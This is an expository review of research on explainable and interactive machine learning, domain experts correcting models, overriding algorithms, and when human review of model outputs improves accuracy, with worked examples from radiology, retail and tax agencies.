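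The second mechanism is learning more about the domain. Displays of taxpayers' histories showed that many people who missed the deadline had been on interest-free payment plans in earlier years and thought they still were. Some taxpayers under 35 had not responded to repeated letters, apparently because the agency had their old addresses. At the conglomerate, an expert who had helped write the criteria for safety documents took a blind test against an early version of the model. When he disputed one of its answers, a data scientist pointed to the relevant passage, and the expert admitted his mistake.

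The third is changing how people work. The revenue agency began emailing younger taxpayers, and more of them paid on time. The conglomerate's system highlighted the few words behind each assessment, and reviewers could compare them with the full document, override the result and leave a comment. Data scientists used these corrections to retrain the model. The designers of the sepsis project had assumed that nurses regularly walked around the waiting room to check on patients, but the nurses turned out to be too busy.

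The highlighted words are an explanation the reviewer can check, since she has the document in front of her. The revenue agency's solution is less convincing. It combined a neural network with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and used the forest to show which factors mattered. If the forest puts a taxpayer's risk at 60% and the network puts it at 90%, the average is 75%. The factors from the forest explain the 60%, but not why the network's estimate is higher.

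Narrowing a gap is also not always an improvement. In these projects, experts learned from the model and revised what they counted as a correct answer, and developers could then use the revised answers to train and judge the model. Experts and model could therefore converge on a mistake, as with Fusion. The revenue agency can guard against this because it eventually learns who paid. A reviewer of safety documents has no such check unless the company also tracks accidents.

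The evidence comes from 15 interviews with 11 people, mostly developers and managers. The listed job titles include no triage nurses or call-centre workers. The researchers chose projects where the organisation had made real efforts to explain its model, and they caution that the long-term effects are unknown. The mechanisms therefore plausibly describe how these projects progressed, but other organisations that copy them may not get the same results.

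Domain experts also differ from one another. Pieper and Gleasure (2025), in *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence*, studied an image-diagnosis system in the radiology branch of a medical care centre and found that specialists and non-specialists used it very differently. They argue that this difference drove repeated improvements in the algorithms, people's understanding and their working routines. They draw on research in which less experienced people learn by watching experts, and experts learn by having to explain what they do. If they are right, a hospital may lose some of this learning when each doctor consults the tool alone.

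### Overruling a rule that people understand

Being able to see how a model works can make people less willing to follow it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owned Coach and Kate Spade.

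For half of the decisions, employees saw recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they saw recommendations from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and was hard for them to follow.

Users accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often than the simple rule's, and they also performed better with the opaque model when uncertainty was high. According to Brown, when the two models were about equally good, overruling the simple rule led to more products running out, fewer sales and less revenue.

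DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why. They blame "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they think they understand a complicated process better than they do. When the rule produced a surprising number, employees made up stories about how it had done so and found reasons in those stories to change the number.

Suppose a store sold 10, 12 and 20 handbags in the last three weeks, and the rule gives these weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends

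$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 20 = 15.6$$

or about 16 bags. An employee remembers that there was a street festival last week, decides that the 20 was a fluke, and sends 12. She has understood the rule correctly, and the festival really happened. But she doesn't know how many of the 20 sales it caused. If most of the customers came for a new colour, the store will run out.

An experienced employee can probably find a plausible reason to override almost any recommendation, good or bad. If she is as likely to find one for a good recommendation as for a bad one, her overrides are no better than random, and when the tool is usually right, most of the recommendations she rejects will be good. The opaque model gave her less information to base such reasons on, so she overrode fewer of its recommendations.

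Seeing a formula had the opposite effect in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, where people stuck more closely to a bad prediction. The two results are compatible because a formula describes how a model treats every case but not which cases it gets wrong. Laypeople busy with the numbers missed an obvious exception, and experienced employees saw exceptions that didn't exist.

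But the Tapestry experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a visible rule. The two models used different data, and employees knew that their colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque one. The researchers think this reassured people, an effect they call "social proofing". A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same recommendations from the same model and show the rule to only half of them. It would also include bad recommendations from the opaque model, since employees who don't question it may accept those too.

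Companies may be able to reduce bad overrides without hiding the rule. IESE Business School describes research on seven sales campaigns at the fashion retailer Zara, where most managers overrode a pricing tool more often when it gave them too many recommendations to check. Zara then gave managers feedback on the revenue they had earned and made that feedback easier to interpret. Those who had overridden the tool most began following it more. The feedback explained the results of the managers' own decisions, which a description of the tool's formula can't do.

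Some human overrides of algorithms are worth keeping. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that human interventions in algorithmic pricing can reduce a firm's profits but vary greatly in quality. The losses came especially from interventions that looked likely to do badly in advance. A company could therefore require a second opinion on those interventions and allow the rest.

### Do routines matter more than the display?

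All three tools in the hospital study gave results without reasons, but only the chest radiologists regularly used them, so explanations can't account for the difference. This doesn't establish that working routines matter more than what appears on the screen, because no department had explanations and the study can't show how much good ones would have helped. The departments also differed in ways that have little to do with routine. A chest radiologist can investigate a circle on a CT scan by looking at the scan's many other images, but a pediatric radiologist has only one X-ray to look at, whatever their habits.

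Changing only the display can also have a large effect. Heat maps had one in Senoner and colleagues' study of factory inspectors, though not in Jabbour and colleagues' study of clinicians. The claim that routines matter more than the display is therefore too general.

The value of an explanation seems to depend on the routine around it. The conglomerate's highlighted passages were useful partly because reviewers had the authority to override the model and developers used the reviewers' corrections. A heat map might have given the pediatric radiologists grounds to accept or reject a bone age, but in the breast department it would have been one more thing to look at in under three minutes.

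Case studies are good at finding conditions like these. Researchers running a laboratory experiment on sepsis alerts would probably have assumed, as the designers did, that someone was walking around the waiting room. But a case study covers a few organisations that differ in many ways at once, so it can't measure how much each difference contributes.

A hospital could measure this by randomly providing heat maps in some reading sessions and, independently, more time per patient in some. If heat maps helped only when radiologists had more time, buying better explanations without hiring more radiologists would waste money. The hospital would need to judge the diagnoses against biopsies and later medical records, because judging them against colleagues' opinions would bring back the problem with the labels.

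## Interactive machine learning in data science and the gap in information-systems research

Much of the workplace research on radiologists, recruiters and tax officials comes from information systems, the field that studies how people and organisations use technology. Its researchers have been interested in explanations since expert systems. But in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues (2023) argue that the field has contributed little on interactive machine learning in data science, the work of building models and drawing conclusions from data. If they are right, an organisation that builds its own models has little research to help it decide who should inspect them and when.

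### Where domain experts could look inside

If a hospital builds its own pneumonia model, its data scientists make choices at several stages, and a radiologist could catch different mistakes at each one.

| Stage | What the data scientists decide | What a radiologist could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | What the model should predict | The prediction arrives too late to affect treatment |
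| Collecting data | Which X-rays and labels to use | The sick patients come from a different ward, with different equipment |
| Preparing data | Which images to crop or discard | The crop removes the base of the lungs |
| Training | Which algorithm and settings to use | The model relies on a tag, which she can mark as irrelevant |
| Evaluating | Which test the model has to pass | The model gets many diagnoses right for bad reasons |
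| Deploying | What doctors see on the screen | Nobody has time to read the explanation |
| Monitoring | When to retrain | A new scanner has changed what the model responds to |

Radiologists usually help frame the problem and supply the labels, and they use the finished tool. But they seldom see the model's reasons during training and evaluation, when correcting those reasons would be easiest. According to Pfeuffer and colleagues, data scientists often concentrate on technical matters and miss what a domain expert would know. A project too often ends when the model does well on test images the team set aside at the start. Those images usually come from the same source as the training images, so a shortcut the model learned in training also works on the test.

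### The argument for a gap

The case that research has neglected this part of the work runs roughly as follows:

1. Information-systems researchers have mostly studied explanations that go one way, from the system to the person.
2. Interactive machine learning grew up in computer science and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.
3. So researchers know little about models in organisations that both explain themselves and accept corrections.

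The conclusion also assumes that computer scientists haven't studied organisations either, which seems mostly true. Teso and Kersting tested their correction method with simulated users, and the people who edited explanations in EluciDebug did so for 30 minutes in a study, not as part of a job.

Brasse, Broder and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in information systems*, analysed 180 papers from a January 2022 search. In 83% of them, one purpose of the explanations was to justify a system or its decisions. About three quarters of the papers developed new explanation methods, and 71% of those did not test the method with users. Only nine papers tested a method with its intended users in a real setting. One of them tested a telecommunications company's fraud-detection system, which reduced losses.

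The field has produced many one-way explanations but far fewer studies of people using them at work. Brasse and colleagues found only four papers on how organisations put explanations into practice, and they describe the organisational perspective as "mainly neglected". Another five papers designed explanations to help developers understand their models, but none tested them with a developer.

Brasse and colleagues recommend more interactive explanations, by which they mean displays that let people explore a model and that adapt to the user's needs. A loan officer could use one to see what would happen if an applicant earned more, but she still couldn't tell the model to stop using the applicant's phone-charging habits.

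*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard et al., 2026) reviews 107 experiments with users, which show a similar pattern. Most were online and few were in the field. Many used mock-ups, written scenarios or a person secretly playing the part of the system, because these methods let researchers control exactly what participants see. These methods also rule out interactive machine learning, since participants have no model to correct.

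Reinhard and colleagues' framework for organising the results also runs in one direction. An explanation affects what a person thinks, which affects whether she accepts the advice, which affects how well she does the task. Feedback to the system appears near the end, as one sign of a user's engagement. In interactive machine learning, that feedback would change the model and therefore the next explanation. The review includes an exception, Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment with healthcare workers, but it came from human-computer interaction research.

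Computer scientists developed the main methods for correcting explanations. In *Explainability in Interactive Machine Learning*, Pfeuffer (2021) described the combination of explanation and interaction as still an emerging area. He found 33 articles on it and identified four avenues that information-systems scholars could pursue. The small total supports the claim of a gap, but it also suggests that information-systems researchers may have neglected the combination partly because hardly anyone had studied it yet.

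A lack of training may be another reason. In *Machine learning in information systems*, Abdel-Karim, Pfeuffer and Hinz (2021) found 441 papers that used machine learning as a research tool in ten of the field's journals from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 272 appeared in one technically oriented journal, *Decision Support Systems*, and only 12 in *MIS Quarterly*, one of the field's leading journals. They also surveyed 110 information-systems scholars in Germany, most of them doctoral candidates. About 93% had no dedicated machine-learning course in their doctoral programme, and 74% wanted one.

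Abdel-Karim and colleagues suspect that leading journals are wary of methods that reviewers can't follow. They had the scholars rate each method from 1 (transparent) to 5 (opaque), then tested whether the ratings predicted where papers appeared. Their fitted equation implies that a paper in their sample had about a 36% chance of being in a top journal if its method scored 1, and about 20% if it scored 5. But the ratings explain very little of the variation in where papers appeared, and the pattern may arise because researchers prefer to send technical papers to technical journals.

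This evidence bears on the gap only indirectly. The count would include a paper that used a neural network as a tool to sort customer reviews, even if nobody saw an explanation or corrected anything. The evidence does suggest that few people in the field have had the training to build a correctable model and study it in use.

**Can the counts be compared?** The four reviews counted different things in different places:

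| Review | What it counted | Where and when | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeuffer | Articles on explainable and interactive machine learning | Research databases, to 2021 | 33 |
| Abdel-Karim and colleagues | Papers using machine learning as a research tool | Ten information-systems journals, 2009–2019 | 441 |
| Brasse and colleagues | Papers on explainable AI, leaving out expert systems and earlier reviews | 105 journals and 17 conferences, to January 2022, plus papers linked by citation | 180 |
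| Reinhard and colleagues | Experiments on how explanations affect users | 20 outlets in two fields, 2000 to May 2025, plus papers linked by citation | 107 |

The 33 articles may not all come from information systems, so dividing 33 by 180 does not give a valid estimate (18%) of how much of the field's explanation research is interactive. Brasse and colleagues searched for "explainable" or "comprehensible" together with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". That search could easily miss a paper about employees who correct a "transparent" model. None of the three larger reviews used "interactive" as a search term, so they can't establish how rare such papers are.

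Researchers know little about how organisations use models that both explain their outputs and can be corrected, though at least one such model has been studied. In the American conglomerate that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied, reviewers saw the words behind each safety assessment, and data scientists retrained the model on their corrections. But that evidence comes from a few interviews about one system, and it doesn't show how much the explanations improved the corrections. Grønsund and Aanestad watched people alter an algorithm over two years, but explanations were not their subject.

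The people who claim that this gap exists also have an interest in the claim. Pfeuffer wrote the scoping review, co-wrote the survey of machine learning in the field, and led the main attempt to fill the gap. The reviews by Brasse and colleagues and by Reinhard and colleagues matter more because they come from other groups and also support the claim.

### XIL-ADR

That attempt is a method called XIL-ADR. XIL stands for explanatory interactive machine learning. ADR is action design research, in which researchers build a system together with the people who have a problem and study what they learn along the way. Pfeuffer and colleagues put the two together so that data scientists and domain experts examine a model's reasons in repeated cycles. Each cycle has five activities:

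1. The team builds a first model or, in later cycles, improves the data and retrains it.
2. They measure its accuracy and display explanations of its predictions.
3. They discuss whether the reasons make sense, and whether they can trust the labels.
4. They record what they have learned and decide whether to continue, stop and rethink, or move towards using the model.
5. If they continue, they choose what to change next, such as the data, the algorithm, the parts of images that people mark, or the display.

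Pfeuffer and colleagues recommend including "model breakers", people such as domain experts or auditors who try to find faults. An auditor might notice a legal problem that neither a radiologist nor a data scientist would see.

They tried the method on a model that sorted chest X-rays into normal, viral pneumonia and Covid-19. The images came from a prize-winning public collection that many other researchers had used. The project went through three cycles, and the last one split into two.

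| Model | Accuracy | Problem the team found |
|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 91.1% | The model used a letter "R" printed on some X-rays |
| Second cycle, with irrelevant areas penalised | 94.5% | The model used signs of the patient's age |
| Third cycle, children only, without Covid-19 | 93.9% | The same child might appear in both the training and test images |
| Third cycle, with new images for two of the three groups | 67.2% | The model confused Covid-19 with other pneumonia in another hospital's images |

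A heat map showed that the model relied heavily on the "R", which marks the patient's right side, to identify Covid-19. Pfeuffer and colleagues suggest that newer machines or particular hospitals may print the letter more often. Patients with Covid-19 also often lay face down, which made it more practical to place the marker on the detector.

To stop the model from using such marks, the team hired crowdworkers to outline the torso, lungs and throat in nearly 3,000 images. The team then trained the model with Schramowski and colleagues' version of the penalty on wrong reasons, which discouraged it from using anything outside the outlines. Accuracy rose, and the new explanations looked promising. Those for Covid-19 showed clouds of small points in the lungs.

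Three computer scientists, three information-systems researchers and four physicians went through the explanations in an online meeting. Only the physicians wondered why the model was marking areas around the shoulders. In children, the ends of the bones there have not yet fused, so the shoulders show whether a patient is still growing. The team checked the data and found that all the normal and viral pneumonia X-rays came from children, while most of the Covid-19 patients were adults, so the model could do well by telling children from adults.

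This is good evidence that domain experts can find a problem that data scientists overlook. The problem did not show in the accuracy score, which had risen by more than three points. The other researchers who used these images could have made the same mistake, and Pfeuffer and colleagues found very few papers that addressed it.

The case also shows that correcting an explanation can't make up for missing data. Someone can add a hospital tag to a healthy patient's X-ray but can't turn a child's chest into an adult's. If the model had been told to ignore the shoulders, the size of the ribs and lungs would still have indicated the patient's age. The team needed X-rays of healthy adults and of adults with other kinds of pneumonia, which marking the existing images could not have produced.

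They took those images from a larger American collection but kept the Covid-19 images from the original one. Accuracy fell to 67.2%. The fall doesn't measure how much the earlier model had depended on age, because the new images differed in other ways too. Since the Covid-19 images still came from a separate source, the new model may also have taken a shortcut by learning to recognise the source instead of the disease. The poor results on Covid-19 images from Hannover Medical School are consistent with this. At that point, the team stopped to rethink the project.

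Pfeuffer and colleagues present the project as an illustration. It has no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell whether the explanations, the physicians or the regular meetings about the model made the difference. A team that skipped the method but read the documentation might have found the age problem sooner, because the source dataset's title contained the word "pediatric". The people who ran the project had also designed the method, and one of them, Kersting, co-invented CAIPI.

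The researchers hoped that experts would also learn from the model. They suggest that the clouds of points might reflect changes in blood vessels caused by Covid-19. Physicians could investigate this, but nobody has confirmed it, and the points first appeared in a model that could succeed by recognising children. The project did not test whether the physicians became better at reading X-rays.

The method also leaves much of the original gap open. In ordinary action design research, a team tries to change something in an organisation and studies what happens, but in XIL-ADR most of the changes are to the model. The pneumonia model was never used on a ward, so the case doesn't show who would pay for the physicians' time, whether they could overrule the data scientists, or what would happen if someone objected the week before a launch.

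### Data scientists and their charts

XIL-ADR only works if data scientists can read explanations correctly. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools to look for common problems in a dataset, such as missing values, and then surveyed another 197. One tool was SHAP, and the other produced a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much and misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

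Suppose someone has filled in the missing ages in a dataset with the average, 38. A chart of how age affects predicted income might then have a spike at 38. A data scientist could suspect a problem with the data, or she could decide that people get promoted at about that age and move on.

The finding matters for Rudin's case for interpretable models because a generalised additive model shows exactly how it computes each prediction, yet even a faithful chart doesn't help someone who misunderstands it. The finding also complicates the usual division of labour, in which data scientists understand the explanations and domain experts understand the subject. If neither can read the chart properly, discussing it may only produce a more convincing story about the spike.

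Teams could check for this with little effort. Before discussing a model, each person could write down what a chart implies about one case, such as whether the prediction would rise if the patient were older. The team could then change the age and run the model. If someone predicted the wrong direction, either they misread the chart or the chart is misleading in that case, and the team should find out which before relying on the chart.

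### When software writes the analysis

Automated modelling software tries many algorithms and settings and keeps whichever scores best on a chosen test. An agent built on a language model can also write code to clean the data, train a model, read the results, revise its code and draft a report. A data scientist may then see only the finished analysis.

The X-ray project shows why this could be a problem. Software that selected models only by test accuracy would have chosen the 94.5% model, which used the age shortcut, over the 67.2% model that replaced it. Test accuracy alone would also have given no reason to consult a physician about shoulders.

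But an agent could also have done better than the people did. It could have read the documentation for every source, found the word "pediatric", and compared the patients' ages across the groups where the records include them. Software can easily do these checks, which people find tedious, provided someone requests them or the agent runs them unprompted. A domain expert may still be needed to recognise growing bones on an X-ray, or to know that a treatment changes which patients get which kind of scan.

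Reviewing an agent's work involves explanations of both the agent's choices, such as why it discarded 200 images, and the model it built, such as why that model diagnosed pneumonia in a particular patient. Reinhard and colleagues distinguish between an explanation and the thing it explains, which is useful here because a good explanation of either the choices or the model can hide ignorance of the other. For example, an agent might describe its data cleaning clearly and correctly without having checked whether the model uses the letter "R".

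The agent's code helps with the first kind. A written summary may leave out a step that affected the result, but the code shows which images the program discarded. It doesn't show what a neural network learned from the remaining images, so the reviewer still has to examine the model.

The review workload is another obstacle. If an agent builds 40 candidate models overnight and an expert needs 30 minutes to inspect each one, she has 20 hours of work. She will probably look only at the model with the best score, which may be the one that relies on the most effective shortcut. A team could instead have the agent run a fixed set of checks on every candidate and show her a few models that reach similar accuracy for different reasons. This resembles Ross and colleagues' suggestion that an expert choose among models that use different rules.

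Reinhard and colleagues call for new kinds of explanation for agents and for research on the long-term effects of delegating work to them. Many of the outcomes in their review, such as whether a person accepts advice, suit someone who receives one recommendation at a time. A person supervising an agent has to decide which of its many choices to examine. If the agent writes code, a high acceptance rate might only mean that she didn't read it.

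### Studies that would close the gap

The easiest study would be a new literature review that replaces four incompatible counts with a single count. Researchers could search the literature in information systems, computer science and human-computer interaction with the same terms, including "interactive", "feedback" and "correction". For each paper, they would record whether users saw explanations, whether their feedback changed the model, and whether the study took place in a working organisation.

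An experiment could then measure whether explanation and correction are worth more together than apart. Researchers would give teams of data scientists and domain experts the same project, with several shortcuts planted in the data. They would randomly assign each team to one of four arrangements. The numbers here are invented to show the calculation:

| Share of planted shortcuts removed | Experts can't correct the model | Experts can correct the model |
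|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 20% | 25% |
| Explanations | 40% | 70% |

Explanations add 20 points when experts can't correct the model themselves, perhaps because they can still complain to an engineer. They add 45 points when experts can. The combination is therefore worth

$$(70 - 25) - (40 - 20) = 25$$

points more than the separate effects would suggest. If the real figure were close to zero, an organisation could buy explanations and correction tools separately and expect the same benefit. Most existing experiments can't estimate this figure because they vary only the explanation.

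The final test data should come from a different hospital or company, so that teams gain nothing by keeping a shortcut. The researchers should also plant unusual but genuine patterns and count how often experts wrongly remove them. Afterwards, the experts would judge new cases without the model to show whether they had learned anything about their subject.

Laboratory projects don't reproduce office politics, so researchers would also need to follow real projects for a year or more. For every objection a domain expert raised, they could record what she saw, whom she told, whether anyone changed the model, and whether the next version was better on later cases. If most objections never reached an engineer, better heat maps would do little good. If engineers acted on the objections and the model got worse, the experts might need better explanations or a second opinion.

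To study agents, researchers could have reviewers approve or reject the agents' finished analyses, half of which contain a planted flaw. Some reviewers would see only the agent's report, while others would also see the code and explanations of the fitted model. The reviewers would be data scientists, domain experts or pairs with one of each. Pairs would have half as long for each analysis as individuals, because otherwise they might catch more flaws just by working twice as many person-hours.

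## When human oversight improves outcomes

A hospital that asks a radiologist to check a model's diagnoses expects her to catch its mistakes, but she will also sometimes overrule a correct diagnosis. Her review helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026) judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from a system's operation. By this standard, a hospital where a radiologist signs every report still has to compare outcomes with and without her review to find out whether the oversight works.

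Augmentation means that a person working with a model does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. Suppose a radiologist is right 75% of the time by herself and 92% of the time with a model that is right 95% of the time on its own. This is augmentation without synergy, because the model alone would have diagnosed more patients correctly.

### The break-even condition

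As before, *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, and the radiologist ends up right at a rate of *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong. Her accuracy after review is therefore *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, while the model's accuracy without her is *p*. Review beats the model alone only when her accuracy is higher, that is, when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,(1-a)$$

The left side is the share of all cases in which she corrects a wrong output, and the right side is the share in which she replaces a correct output with a wrong one.

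Suppose the reviewer keeps 95% of the model's correct outputs and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. The table shows her results on 2,000 X-rays with two different models.

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 80 | 95 |
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs she corrects | 120 | 30 |
| Right after review | 1,640 (82%) | 1,835 (about 92%) |

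The reviewer raises the weaker model's accuracy by two points and lowers the stronger model's by about three. She is equally skilled in both cases, but the stronger model leaves her fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to change wrongly.

Solving for *p* gives the model accuracy at which her review stops helping:

$$p^{*} = \frac{b}{b + (1-a)} = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.05} \approx 86\%$$

A reviewer who corrects 30% of the errors made by a model that is right 95% of the time improves accuracy only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 1.6% of its correct outputs. If the model were right 99% of the time and she wrongly changed 5% of its correct outputs, she would lower accuracy even if she corrected every error.

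Both rates will probably change as models improve. A better model's remaining errors may be on images that radiologists also find hard, which would lower *b*. The radiologist may also learn to overrule the model less often, which would raise *a* and probably lower *b* further. If she accepts every output, *a* is 1, *b* is 0, and the hospital is paying for her review even though it doesn't change any results.

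### Reasons to keep a reviewer anyway

The condition counts every error equally, but a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second scan. If each error she corrects would have cost *L*₁ and each error she introduces costs *L*₂, review is worth having, before her salary, when

$$(1-p)\,b\,L_1 > p\,(1-a)\,L_2$$

With the 95% model, she corrects 30 errors and introduces 95, so her review improves outcomes only if the errors she corrects are, on average, a little over three times as harmful as the ones she introduces. That is plausible if she mostly catches missed tumours and mostly adds false alarms, but not if she also dismisses tumours the model found.

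Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, suggest that researchers score people and models by the expected harm from their errors, instead of by accuracy alone, in areas such as radiology and bail decisions, where rare errors can be extremely harmful. Scoring this way supports human oversight only if people actually reduce those errors. A hospital shouldn't assume that they do, because a radiologist gets little practice at catching a kind of mistake she sees twice a year.

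There are also reasons for human oversight other than average accuracy. The law may not allow a model to decide alone, in which case the right measure is augmentation, or whether the person does better with the model than without it. Someone refused a loan or a welfare payment may be owed a decision by a person who can consider circumstances the model has no input for. A hospital may also need people who can still read X-rays when the model fails, and they can lose that skill if they don't use it.

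These reasons don't all call for the same kind of review. Someone checking whether a model gets worse after a hospital buys a new scanner can examine a sample of outputs each week and doesn't need the power to change each patient's report. Someone who hears appeals must be able to change the outcome, but only in the cases that people appeal.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. These experiments produced 370 separate results. To combine results from very different tasks, the researchers expressed each one as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

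On average, people with a model did worse than the better of the two alone, so there was no synergy (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did do better than people alone, which is augmentation (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). This gain may be overestimated, because the researchers found signs that journals had favoured studies reporting it. They found no such signs for synergy.

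The averages hide enormous variation, and some of it followed a pattern:

| Results | Average synergy (*g*) |
|---|---|
| The person alone beat the model | 0.46 |
| The model alone beat the person | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | 0.19 |

The estimate for creative tasks comes from only 34 results, and the true effect could be zero, although the difference from the estimate for decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the work divides more naturally between people and models in creative tasks. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the details to the model. In most decision experiments, the person and the model each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them.

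The break-even condition helps to explain the first two rows, because a more accurate model is harder to improve on. Vaccaro and colleagues add that people who are better at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust the model. They point to experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for several tasks, including these two:

| | People alone | Model alone | Together |
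|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The model was equally accurate on the hotel review and bird tasks, so its accuracy can't explain why human oversight improved results only on birds. On hotel reviews, people spoiled four more answers in every hundred than they fixed. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no good basis for overruling the model. On birds, the model made 27 mistakes in every hundred answers and people added a net 17 correct answers, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

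A better model can improve outcomes even if human review then starts to reduce accuracy. In the earlier example, review raised the old model's accuracy from 80% to 82% but lowered the new model's from 95% to about 92%, which still left patients better off than before. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found the largest gains over people alone where the model outperformed the people. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far when it infers from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

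Neither explaining the system's outputs nor showing its confidence made a statistically significant difference to synergy or augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on both and more on how people and models divide the work.

The null result weakens the case for explanations as a general remedy, but it doesn't show that they never matter. It averages over displays as different as a traced path through a maze and a list of highlighted words. Experiments on single decisions have found that some explanations help people reject bad advice while others make them more compliant, and a mixture of the two would be expected to average near zero. The result also comes mostly from comparing experiments that differed in other ways.

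The experiments also provide little evidence about newer models and working arrangements. All of them appeared before July 2023, and more than 95% of the systems gave advice to a person who made the final decision.

### Explanations with and without feedback

People in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined how the experiments in all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis were set up. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, which would have told participants the correct answer after each decision. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback.

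Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in the results with and without it:

| Conditions | Number of results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The last two rows cover experiments in which people saw explanations. When people never found out whether they had been right, they did clearly worse with the model than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. When they did get this feedback, the estimate is positive, although its interval includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations.

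A radiologist who sees a heat map and then learns the true diagnosis can gradually work out which heat maps accompany mistakes. Without the diagnosis, she can only judge whether a heat map looks convincing. Berger and colleagues found that, in three experiments with detailed enough data, people moved towards a better-performing model over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from.

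But the comparison is correlational. None of the experiments in the 74 papers gave feedback to only some participants to test its effect. The researchers who chose to give feedback may also have chosen different tasks, models or people. If they tended to pick tasks that people are good at, for example, synergy would have been higher anyway. Berger and colleagues added the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect never changed. That helps, but it can't rule out differences nobody recorded or several small differences acting together. And 24 results from a few papers is a small sample. I would treat the finding as a good reason to run the experiment, but not yet as a reason to expect feedback to make explanations work.

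Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from outcomes that arrive late or are unreliable. A biopsy result may take weeks, and by then the radiologist has forgotten the heat map. A hospital could instead let her practise on old cases with known outcomes before she reviews the model's output for new patients.

### Could anyone have found the right answer?

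The claim that people in these experiments decided badly is open to another objection. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one.

Suppose a model predicts whether flights will be delayed and is right 80% of the time. A participant who knows nothing else about the flights should follow it every time. Over 20 flights, she will follow about four wrong predictions. A researcher who counts these will report over-reliance, even though the participant had no better strategy.

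The best decision also depends on what each outcome is worth. In one of Hullman and colleagues' examples, a participant gains $0.50 for booking a flight that leaves on time and loses $1 for booking one that is delayed. If she doesn't book, she loses $0.50 when the flight is on time and gains $0.80 when it is delayed. If *d* is the chance of a delay, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5*d* on average and not booking is worth −0.5 + 1.3*d*, so she should book only if *d* is below about 36%. When the chance of a delay is 40%, she should turn the flight down even though it will probably leave on time. A researcher who scored her choice by whether the flight was actually delayed would mark it as a mistake 60% of the time.

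Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only seven gave participants enough information to work out the best response in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. In at least 25, participants could not have worked it out even in principle. Researchers also often paid participants by one rule and judged them by another, or paid them all the same amount regardless of their answers.

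A study can show that a model does better alone than people do with its help, even if the participants weren't told how often the model was wrong or how serious each mistake was. If people with the model were right 69% of the time and the model alone was right 73% of the time, the model alone was better on that task. Hullman and colleagues accept comparisons of this kind. But researchers can't conclude from them that people are biased, or that they would do equally badly if they had that information.

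Hullman and colleagues argue that if an experiment relies on an expert's own sense of how often pneumonia occurs, it tests whether her prior beliefs match the researchers' data as well as how well she uses the model. They suggest recording her own prediction first and treating it as part of the available information. The researchers can then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with both her prediction and the model's. If the ideal decision-maker would do barely better than the model alone, no explanation or training could have produced much synergy, and the hospital should look for a reviewer who knows something the model doesn't.

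They also distinguish four sources of lost performance. A radiologist may misjudge how often the model errs, misread what is on the screen, infer too much or too little from it, or know the best choice and still not make it. A heat map mostly affects what she reads from the screen, and it won't show her, for example, that the model misses one in ten cases of pneumonia.

### What an overseer needs

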